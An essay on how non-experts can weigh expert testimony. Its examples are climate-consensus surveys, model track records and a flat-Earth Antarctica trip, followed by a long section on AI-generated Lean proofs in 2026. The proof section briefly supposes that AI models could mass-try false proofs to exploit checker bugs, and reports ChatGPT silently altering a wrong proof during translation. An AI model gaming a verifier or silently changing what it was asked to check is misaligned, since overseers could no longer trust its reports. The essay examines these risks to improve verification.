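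P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay the same. Someone who repeats 80% of X's true opinions and 80% of X's false ones also adds nothing. Y's agreement counts only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong, either because Y has separate evidence or because Y checks X's reasons. A colleague who filters out some false reports before repeating the rest meets this condition, which is why David Coady objected that a follower's agreement can sometimes count.

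The number of scientists who agree can matter even if each is a weak critic. Suppose each scientist who examines X's argument would accept it if it were right, and would accept it 80% of the time if it were wrong. Each one who agrees then multiplies the odds that the argument is right by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Ten who agree multiply the odds by about 9, and thirty by about 800. This works only if the scientists would overlook different mistakes.

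The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how the experts influence one another may assume that they are independent and count how many hold each view. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often learn from the same teachers and colleagues, and that novices can know this. His answer seems right, but he accepted that near-unanimity among scientists carries weight, because they have enough reason to criticise one another. When the two sides are closer in number, the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent. Goldman would not believe creationists about evolution even if they outnumbered biologists.

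### Surveys of climate scientists

Researchers have measured agreement about the climate by counting papers and by asking scientists. In the best-known count, John Cook and colleagues (2013) had volunteers classify the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011, with at least two people rating each. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans were causing global warming. Of those that did, 97% agreed that humans were causing it. The volunteers worked with Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts doubts about climate change, which may have biased them. As a check, the team asked the scientists who wrote the papers to rate their own work, and the ratings from 1,200 of them gave almost the same result.

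David Legates and colleagues objected that only 41 of the abstracts explicitly stated that humans had caused most of the warming. This is a fair caution about the 97%, which includes many abstracts that only implied some human influence. But scientists seldom restate in an abstract what they think their readers already accept. The economist Richard Tol criticised the sampling and the raters' inconsistency, and calculated that the true figure was about 91%. Cook's team replied that his correction implied roughly 300 additional sceptical papers that nobody had found. Tol himself had little doubt that most of the literature supported a human cause.

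In 2021 Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry examined a random sample of 3,000 from the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012. They found four sceptical papers and concluded that agreement exceeded 99%. David Dentelski and colleagues objected that Lynas's team had counted papers without a position as agreeing. Leaving those papers out lowers the figure only slightly, to about 99.5%, but the figure is then based on about a third of the sample.

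Goldman's formula suggests a more serious problem, which is that thousands of papers can agree without each having tested what causes the warming. A soil scientist who wrote that storing carbon in soil would help to limit climate change could count as agreeing in Cook's study without ever having investigated the cause. Sandman (2017), a risk communication consultant, points out that most expert opinions are second-hand, because experts often rely on what colleagues say the main studies found.

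Surveys of scientists can at least separate the specialists from the rest. Bart Verheggen and colleagues (2014) found that 90% of scientists with more than ten climate papers named greenhouse gases as the main cause of recent warming. When Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,780 Earth scientists, 91% said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Among 153 whose climate expertise the team had confirmed from their publications, 98.7% said so. Agreement was highest among the people best placed to notice a mistake, as one would expect if the claim were true. But doubters may leave the field or have trouble publishing, and no survey of those who remain can rule this out.

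### Qualifications and motives

Formal qualifications, which Goldman treats as ratings by other experts, do little to settle the American dispute, since the five authors have doctorates and have held senior posts. Other appraisals are more useful. In September 2025 the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had become stronger since 2009. According to Jacob (2025), in *US Energy Department misrepresents climate science in new report*, several scientists cited in the report told the news agency AFP that it misused their research. An outsider can give that complaint some weight without reading the research, because people usually know what their own papers mean.

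An outsider can often discover experts' interests more easily than their errors. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Carbon Brief reports that the energy secretary, a sceptic about climate policy, chose the report's five authors himself, and that they wrote it in two months. Jacob writes that Christy and Curry, another of the authors, have had links to the Heartland Institute, which campaigns against mainstream climate science. The group was dissolved after a lawsuit, but the University of East Anglia notes that the department has not withdrawn the report.

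Climate scientists have interests too, because they need grants, and Goldman warns that an outsider can hardly detect a bias shared by a whole field. The best response is to look for people whose conclusions went against their interests. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) collected the projections that Exxon's own scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. They found that the projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, close to what happened. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the existing temperature records and set up his own analysis, Berkeley Earth, partly funded by a foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch. His team found the same warming as other groups had, and in 2012 he announced that humans were almost entirely the cause.

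### How past projections turned out

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. His example is an eclipse forecast, which anyone in the right place can check on the day without learning astronomy. Someone who repeatedly picks the right answer from many possible ones is unlikely to be guessing.

Global warming is harder to check than an eclipse, because nobody can observe the world's average temperature directly. An outsider must trust the people who combine the thermometer readings. But that requires less trust than believing a climate model, and the two sides agree about the readings. *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) compares 34 models with observations. It uses the same datasets as the scientists Spencer criticises, and gives the warming in two of them as 0.205 °C per decade.

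In 1988 James Hansen of NASA published projections for three scenarios of future emissions. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, compares them with what happened from 1984 onwards:

| | Warming per decade |
|---|---|
| Scenario A, fast growth in emissions | 0.35 °C |
| Scenario B, slower growth | 0.29 °C |
| Scenario C, sharp cuts by 2000 | 0.15 °C |
| Measured | 0.23 °C |

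Hansen considered scenario B the most plausible, and it projected about a quarter too much warming, partly because methane and some industrial gases increased more slowly than he had assumed. A projection is an estimate of how much the Earth will warm *if* emissions follow a certain path, so the path is an auxiliary assumption. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later temperatures. Ten were consistent with the measurements, and the number rose to 14 when the team allowed for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. The team based these corrections on separate estimates of those influences and did not choose them to fit the temperatures, which matters because corrections made afterwards can rescue a bad theory.

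The critics' record also matters. In 2014 Koonin wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that warming had slowed for 16 years and that models had failed to capture this. The apparent slowdown came partly from natural variation and partly from a change in how people measured the sea's temperature, and it did not last.

Newer comparisons give a mixed picture. Research groups around the world periodically run their models through the same set of experiments, and in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather looks at three rounds of these up to late 2025:

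| Models run in about | Average warming since 1970, compared with measurements | Warming in recent years |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About right | Too slow |
| 2011 | About 10% too fast | Too slow |
| 2020 | About 23% too fast | About right |

The middle column is a weaker test than it looks, because the modellers already knew the temperatures up to the time they ran the models. For later years, the models from 2004 and 2011 projected too little warming. The world has warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the past 15 years, though Hausfather thinks natural swings probably explain part of this. The period began with a strong La Niña, when the tropical Pacific is unusually cool, and ended soon after an El Niño, when it is unusually warm. He estimates that human activity is currently warming the world by about 0.27 °C per decade.

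Some of the 2020 models were so sensitive to carbon dioxide that many scientists set them aside as too hot. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may have been a mistake. The team estimated the *transient climate response*. This is how much the Earth has warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if it rises by 1% a year for about 70 years. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 °C. The team found that natural variation had held temperatures down in the decades used to make those estimates. They corrected for this, added satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the Earth, and arrived at 1.9 to 2.6 °C.

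*The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) presents this as proof that scientists had thrown out the right models. Gyuleva told Aris that the result still needed confirmation from other evidence, and Drew Shindell, a climate scientist at Duke University, was not convinced that the satellite measurements were a good way to grade models. An outsider cannot settle that argument, but can see that both ranges are well above zero.

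The critics have a better case about the air several kilometres above the tropics. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, Spencer calls the models' performance there an "epic" failure. Mainstream scientists also find that the models, on average, simulate too much warming in the troposphere. They suspect a combination of natural variation in the Pacific, errors in the models and possibly errors in the satellite data. The models' good record on surface temperature therefore does not guarantee that they are accurate elsewhere.

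### Why the stratosphere cools

More carbon dioxide or a brighter Sun could warm the Earth's surface, so a rise in surface temperature does not show which is the cause. Temperatures higher in the atmosphere can distinguish between the two. The Earth loses heat to space as infrared radiation, some of which carbon dioxide absorbs. When there is more carbon dioxide, the radiation that escapes comes from higher in the troposphere, where the air is colder and radiates less. The Earth then gains more heat than it loses until the surface and the troposphere have warmed.

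In the stratosphere, extra carbon dioxide has the opposite effect. Ozone there warms the air by absorbing ultraviolet sunlight, while carbon dioxide cools it by radiating heat to space. Adding carbon dioxide strengthens this cooling, so the temperature falls. A brighter Sun, by contrast, should warm both the surface and the atmosphere, as Skeptical Science illustrates with a simulation of a Sun 2% brighter.

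Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted the greenhouse pattern in 1967 with a simple model, before there were satellite records to compare it with. They also predicted that the cooling would grow stronger with height. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature*, report what satellites measured between 1986 and 2022:

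| Approximate height | Change in temperature |
|---|---|
| 45 km | −2.22 °C |
| 38 km | −1.95 °C |
| 30 km | −1.75 °C |
| 19 km | −0.56 °C |
| 5.6 km | +0.71 °C |
| 3.1 km | +0.82 °C |

In the top three layers, the cooling was more than ten times as large as the changes that models produce over 37 years from natural variation alone. Carbon dioxide was not the only cause, because the loss of ozone also cooled the stratosphere. But the ozone layer has begun to recover, and Santer, Solomon and colleagues point out in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (2026) that cooling has since weakened in the lower stratosphere while continuing strongly higher up, where ozone matters less. They add that the Department of Energy's report was wrong to deny that satellites had found the expected pattern.

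Few people can check these measurements. Only one group has produced a continuous record of the upper layers detailed enough for this kind of study, and early estimates by two groups differed greatly. Several records cover the lower layers. Christy and Spencer maintain one of these themselves, and it too shows a warming troposphere beneath a cooling lower stratosphere.

The pattern is evidence that greenhouse gases are causing the warming, but it would look the same if the carbon dioxide came from volcanoes. We can rule that out with simple accounting, because people emit roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as accumulates in the air. The oceans and land must therefore be absorbing more than they release. Forster (2026) estimates that the Earth was 1.26 °C warmer in 2016–2025 than in the late nineteenth century, and that human activity caused 1.24 °C of this, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C.

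### Thinking for oneself

Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational for laypeople to refuse to think for themselves, and he later called their trust in experts at least partly blind. Goldman replied that laypeople can have their own reasons for trusting someone, even if they cannot have the expert's reasons.

Whether an outsider can judge between experts depends on the field. Nguyen, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, says that a field has a *litmus test* if people without expertise can recognise success in it. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, and people can trust aeronautical engineers because planes seldom crash. Theoretical physics has no such test, but nuclear engineers depend on it and their reactors work, so outsiders have some reason to trust it too. Other fields may have no connection to anything an outsider can test. In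 those fields, an outsider can see only who wins the prizes and edits the journals, which doesn't rule out corruption because corrupt fields also have prizes and journals.

Climate predictions can take decades to test, but weather forecasters use much of the same physics, and anyone can check tomorrow's forecast. Accurate forecasts support what climate scientists say about how air moves and radiates heat, but give much less support to what they say about the year 2100. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman. It argues for giving up the search for a way to choose between conflicting experts, because it will not reliably lead people to better-justified beliefs. That worry is reasonable when two economists disagree on television, but less convincing when one side's predictions have been open to testing for 40 years.

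In the United States the question has become political. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Tucker Carlson in 2025, "We need to stop trusting the experts", and said that citizens of a democracy have an obligation to do their own research. He called trust in experts a feature of religion and totalitarianism. Boyd (2025), in *Must Democratic Citizens Think for Themselves?*, replied that science would stop if scientists had to rediscover everything, that anyone who researches vaccines without working out virology from scratch is relying on somebody, and that thinking for oneself includes knowing when to listen. Kamran Abbasi, the editor of the *BMJ*, wrote that he would rather have brain surgery from an expert surgeon than from an enthusiastic barber (quoted in HIFA's *Kennedy is wrong*, 2025). This is a good answer to someone who rejects expertise altogether, but it assumes that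 the patient can already tell the surgeon from the barber, which is the problem Goldman set out to solve.

An essay published by LSE on Britain's 2016 EU referendum describes a conflict: learning from experts means letting others think for us, but people in a democracy are supposed to judge for themselves. Citizens can avoid part of this conflict by deferring to experts only on facts. Sandman argues that technical experts deserve no special credibility on values and policy. A voter can accept a physicist's estimate of how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the Earth and still decide independently how much to pay to avoid that warming. But some questions involve both facts and values. For example, any estimate of the economic damage from warming depends partly on how much weight people give to their grandchildren's welfare.

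### The midnight Sun in Antarctica

Some people check claims for themselves. Will Duffy, a pastor from Denver, spent three years organising an expedition to Antarctica for people who believe the Earth is flat and people who do not, according to ScienceAlert. The usual flat-Earth map has the North Pole in the middle and Antarctica round the rim, with the Sun circling above the disc. Seen from the rim, the Sun should move away to the far side every night, so Antarctica should have no midnight Sun. On a tilted globe, the Sun should stay up all day near the South Pole in December. The party camped at Union Glacier, 1,138 km from the Pole at about 80° south, where on a globe the Sun should be about 34° above the horizon at noon and 13° at midnight.

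Four flat-Earth advocates and four opponents went to Antarctica in December 2024. IFLScience recounts that Duffy had promised to concede that the Earth was flat if the Sun set. The Sun stayed up, and they broadcast it live for three days. Jeran Campanella, a well-known flat-Earth YouTuber, had been fairly sure that there was no 24-hour Sun. He said that "sometimes you are wrong in life" and accepted that there was one and that his model of the Earth no longer worked. But most of the flat-Earthers on the trip did not accept that the Earth was round, and one of them, Austin Whitsitt, called the midnight Sun a single data point. He was right that one observation cannot rule out every possible flat Earth, but this one ruled out the map most of them had been using, and they had no other that explained the Sun's path as well as a globe does.

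Many who had stayed at home did not accept even the midnight Sun. Mapping as Process' *another flat earth thingy* (2024) describes how some dismissed Duffy as a shill and one claimed that the party had visited a fake Antarctica. Campanella's report should have carried unusual weight with them, because he risked losing a large flat-Earth audience by making it. But someone who assumes that every witness to a midnight Sun is lying will expect such reports whether or not the Earth is flat. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so no witness can change that person's mind. Duffy told Real Science Radio that most flat-Earthers' belief is tied to their identity.

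They could have done a much cheaper test without trusting anyone. In December the Sun is overhead near the Tropic of Capricorn, which on the flat map is a circle closer to the centre than Melbourne is. If the flat map were right, the Sun would then always be north of a line running due east and west through Melbourne. But anyone there with a compass can watch it rise about 30° south of east.

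## The AI-generated proofs of 2026: trusting a proof that few people have read

A mathematical proof should settle a question completely for anyone who can follow it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede write that proofs give "non-testimonial reasons" to believe a theorem, because a mathematician can in principle check them without trusting anybody. In practice, mathematicians use many theorems whose proofs they have never read, and since the 1970s they have accepted some proofs that nobody could check by hand.

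In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations and had a computer check them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes their description of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 further diagrams, 400 microfiche pages and about 1,200 hours of computer time.

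The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof made mathematics partly empirical. Mathematicians can survey an ordinary proof and see that each step follows. Nobody could survey this one, so they had to trust that the computer had worked as intended, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Paul Teller replied that being able to survey a proof helps people check it but is not what makes it a proof. Even if Teller is right, Tymoczko correctly explained why people believed this theorem.

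In 2005 Georges Gonthier made belief in the four-colour theorem much safer by completing a *formal proof*, written in a language that lets a program check every step, as Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. Readers then had to trust only a small general-purpose checker instead of the special program of 1976. Thomas Hales did the same for his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The referees had spent years on that proof and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that writing the formal proof took about 20 work-years.

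### Hundreds of proofs in a day

AI models now write formal proofs far faster. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is more than 13 million lines long. Claude wrote it in Lean, the language and proof checker that most mathematicians who write formal proofs prefer.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematics, which took its models about three hours each on average. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 open problems among them. The papers offered full solutions to 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

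Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about where the zeta function equals zero. Its truth limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Alpöge published 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no written proof. According to Fukui, he said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had checked the Lean proof on their own machines, and the hypothesis was proved before anyone had written out the argument for human readers.

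### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. Both use definitions, many of them from Mathlib, a shared library that human experts check. A small program called the *kernel* tests whether each step of the proof follows from earlier steps, the definitions or a few basic axioms. It cannot test whether the statement means what its author intended.

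Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, therefore recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. He sets them out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. Nine days later the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for Alpöge's proof, in a joint statement called *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

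| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Yes: the statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had checked it |
| Does the code compile? | Yes: dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes: two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found no difference |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes: Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it |

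Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show why the statement needs checking. His two lines of Lean amount to the claim that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This claim is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean compiles it.

This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the faulty statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the statement excluded zero but also required c to be smaller than a. It would be true and very easy to prove, since aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. The kernel would accept the proof, even though it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

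Even experts can miss such details. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, including the zeta function at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. Fukui recounts that an early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on this value, which nobody had deliberately chosen. If the value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false even if the hypothesis itself were true. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point.

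Some statements are also very long. In 2026 a company called Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Stating the result takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom could prove it. This is reasonable, because a definition that left out a real group would make the list incomplete and the theorem false. But the proof is weaker evidence against a definition that lets too much into the list, because that would make the list easier to prove complete.

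The same question matters for OpenAI's release. About 290 of its theorems came with some Lean code, but in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "came with Lean code" to mean that the main theorem had been checked would be wrong about one time in eight. The code is still valuable where it covers the main result. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a tired reader misses but Lean's kernel catches, and none of the three had any Lean code.

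The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was too big to compile on Buzzard's computer. He told Anthropic he could not vouch for it until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People must also look for cheating, such as an extra axiom that assumes the conclusion. In *Palomar*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean proofs to help people who cannot make these checks themselves.

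### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Anyone who exploited this gap could prove a falsehood, from which any statement follows logically. Three days after Kumar published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a few lines and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

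A separately written checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) blame blind spots that the two programs shared, but De Moura's more detailed account attributes the failure to two unrelated bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but the disproof had been checked with a week-old version. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival system, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, De Moura reported that an AI had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

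Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect well against honest mistakes, because the same mistake is unlikely to trigger both bugs. They protect less well against someone who searches for a false proof that both will accept. If the pair would together accept one false proof in a million, the risk for a single proof is negligible, but someone who tried a million different false proofs would have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. AI models could in principle do this, because they can make a great many attempts. Joachim Breitner, who develops Lean checkers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

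Breitner's answer to the problem was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under his supervision. As de Moura points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the guarantee still depends on set theory being consistent, on Lean's official kernel having checked the proof correctly, and on the software that runs con-leche being free of relevant bugs. To reduce the risk from such bugs, Breitner produced a second version in another programming language. Both versions accepted Alpöge's proof.

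Hales assesses Lean's logic and its software separately. He thinks mathematicians can take "some reassurance" about the logic from a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate between set theory and a logic like Lean's. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), by Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino, reports that work by Werner and Mario Carneiro, who helped to start Mathlib, established that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent together with an assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. Few mathematicians worry about this assumption. Bresolin and Mamino go further and prove that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's logic if and only if it has one in this extended set theory. Hales was blunter about the software, and called the season of the Collatz episode the "summer of Lean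 soundness bugs".

### Is a Lean certificate an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that people have checked in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, he writes that he does not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He accepts that Lean automates the sceptical checking of every step. But mathematicians also improve their own mental pictures by questioning them, and a Lean certificate does not do this for them.

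Friedman is right about most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis, including most mathematicians. They have not run a checker, so they rely on testimony from those who have. But if people could know a theorem only after studying its proof, mathematicians would know very few of the theorems they use. Hardwig makes this argument about experts in general, and it applies equally to mathematics.

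The authority is also unusual because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of his own checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Once he had exported the proof, the checker nanoda took less than 28 minutes to go through it. Someone who repeats this has to trust the checker, as an astronomer trusts a telescope, but not Alpöge, Claude or Sutherland. This reduces Tymoczko's empirical element without removing it.

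Fukui's own case shows how useful such a check can be to an outsider. He is a forensic psychiatrist, and in 2026 he sent a journal a 60-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same total. A referee declined to look for a mistake, saying that such proofs almost always contain one and that it is usually hard to find. The referee advised Fukui to write the proof in Lean with the help of AI.

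Fukui had never used Lean, but he tried to write his proof in it and got stuck at the last step. His paper had shown that certain polynomials were not perfect squares, but the argument needed their values never to be square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but when t is 0 its value is 1, which is a square number. The referee had correctly guessed from past cases that the proof was wrong. To write the proof in Lean, Fukui had to state what he was assuming, and he could then see that he had not proved it.

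### Specification, regress and utility

In 1979, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton, together with Alan Perlis, argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, simplify it, teach it and use it. DeMillo and Lipton see OpenAI's release as "industrial pollution" that wastes mathematicians' limited attention, and they make three objections to relying on Lean.

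They call the first of these problems specification, meaning that somebody has to check the definitions. Their example is Euler's formula, in which the number of corners of a solid minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a hundred years before they defined the solids for which the formula is true, and a kernel could not have done this for them.

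For a famous problem, people can settle the definitions before anyone has a proof, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. They can also restate the result in simpler terms. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly if, for every whole number n, the divisors of n add up to no more than

H + e^H × ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, which is below the formula's value of about 28.32. Sutherland used a formal version of Lagarias's result to connect Alpöge's theorem to this inequality. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can therefore examine a theorem about divisors instead, and check it for individual values of n with a calculator. Any n that violated the inequality would show that there was a serious error somewhere.

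The objection is much stronger for less familiar problems. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured ten formal proofs that OpenAI had published in August. The statements made up only 0.26% of the code, but they contained 218 definitions written for the purpose. For one result, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, the statement is 223 lines long. A person can read it in an afternoon, but only a specialist in Connes's field who also reads Lean can judge whether it matches what he meant, and there are very few such specialists. Kallel and El Louadi add that no program can completely take over this judgement. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program needs a formal version of the question, and someone then has to judge whether that version is right.

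DeMillo and Lipton's second objection is that formal checking leads to a regress, because if a program checks the proof, something else has to check the program, then the software that runs it, and so on. They also warn that one false theorem in a shared library would let people "prove" anything. They are right that formal checking cannot give absolute certainty, but neither can referees. Fukui describes how Vladimir Voevodsky, a celebrated mathematician, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. Nobody had noticed, because people rarely check the difficult technical arguments of an author they trust. When someone finds a bug in a checker, the damage is easy to correct. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, whereas nobody could ask every referee to read every paper again.

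Their last objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct, because readers learn only whether it has been verified. That knowledge can still be useful. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that always works if a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge proved the general version too, so people now know that Miller's test always works, whether or not they understand why. (Another test, known since 2002, does not need the hypothesis.) DeMillo and Lipton's point still applies to the methods in the proof, which nobody can use on other problems until somebody understands them.

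### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Many AI-generated results come as a pair, a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for the kernel to check. The Lean proof can be correct even when the proof in the paper is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, together with a wrong proof, and asked for a translation into Lean. The wrong proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, although the expression itself is then 1. ChatGPT silently corrected the factorisation to (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's acceptance of the result did not show that the original proof was correct.

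Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and it is proved differently. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean has not confirmed the paper's version, but they do not claim that it is false.

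They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, so their argument gives no reason to doubt the main result. The argument matters to people who want to use other results from the paper. A mathematician who borrows the lemma with four derivatives relies on a claim that no kernel has checked, and should work through the written argument or ask someone who has done so.

Better translation would help. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, but a program could still do well on ordinary papers. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a method that splits a written proof into small pieces and translates each separately, which makes it harder for a wrong step to be replaced unnoticed with a right one. So far the method has been demonstrated only in Euclidean geometry, where the steps are unusually clear.

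### Knowing that and understanding why

De Toffoli and Duede go further than the other critics and question whether Alpöge's file should be called a proof. In their view, a proof has to be intelligible, and mathematicians must be able to share its ideas. They point out that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes but still convince people, because experts can understand and repair them.

The dispute is partly about what the word "proof" means. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) contrasts the way people understand proofs with David Hilbert's formal definition, in which a proof is a list of statements that each follow from axioms or earlier statements. Mathematicians liked to cite this definition when they boasted of their subject's certainty, although they never wrote their papers that way. Alpöge's file meets Hilbert's standard but not De Toffoli and Duede's. People have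 just as much reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis whichever meaning they prefer.

The disagreement about substance is smaller than it looks, because knowing that a theorem is true is different from understanding why. Hardwig's B could know something about relativity on an expert's word without being able to follow the mathematics. The AI-generated proofs were new in that, for a few days, there was no expert to ask. Even in the particle physics paper with 99 authors, someone had understood each part of the argument.

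De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than a list of true statements, and people are already trying to make this proof easier to read. According to Fukui, a rewritten version of only 112,827 lines appeared on 25 November. At one minute a line and eight hours a day, the original would take 99 years to read and the new version about eight months. Others have begun a guide to the argument, which is 265 pages long and still leaves 13 assumptions unproved, and three mathematicians have proposed a public project to produce a complete readable proof.

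Sometimes this takes much less time. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be the same distance apart. On the same day, Kallel and El Louadi recount, five mathematicians published a short version of the proof that they had checked themselves, and explained which earlier ideas it used. Anyone with the right training could then do what Friedman asks for.

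### Results that are easy to check

A few results need neither a long formal proof nor an expert's explanation. An *elliptic curve* is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3 and y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at this point crosses it again at x = 1.29 and y = 0.383, which is another solution. The curve's *rank* is roughly the number of fractional solutions you need to start with to reach all the others by drawing lines like this.

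Curves of high rank are very hard to find. In 2024 Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun announced one of rank at least 29. But once somebody has published a curve and 29 points, a home computer can check the claim quickly. It puts each point into the equation to see that it fits, then calculates one number from all 29, which is zero if any point is redundant. The check works the same way whether a mathematician or an AI found the curve and points. It cannot rule out a higher rank, so the claim is only "at least 29".

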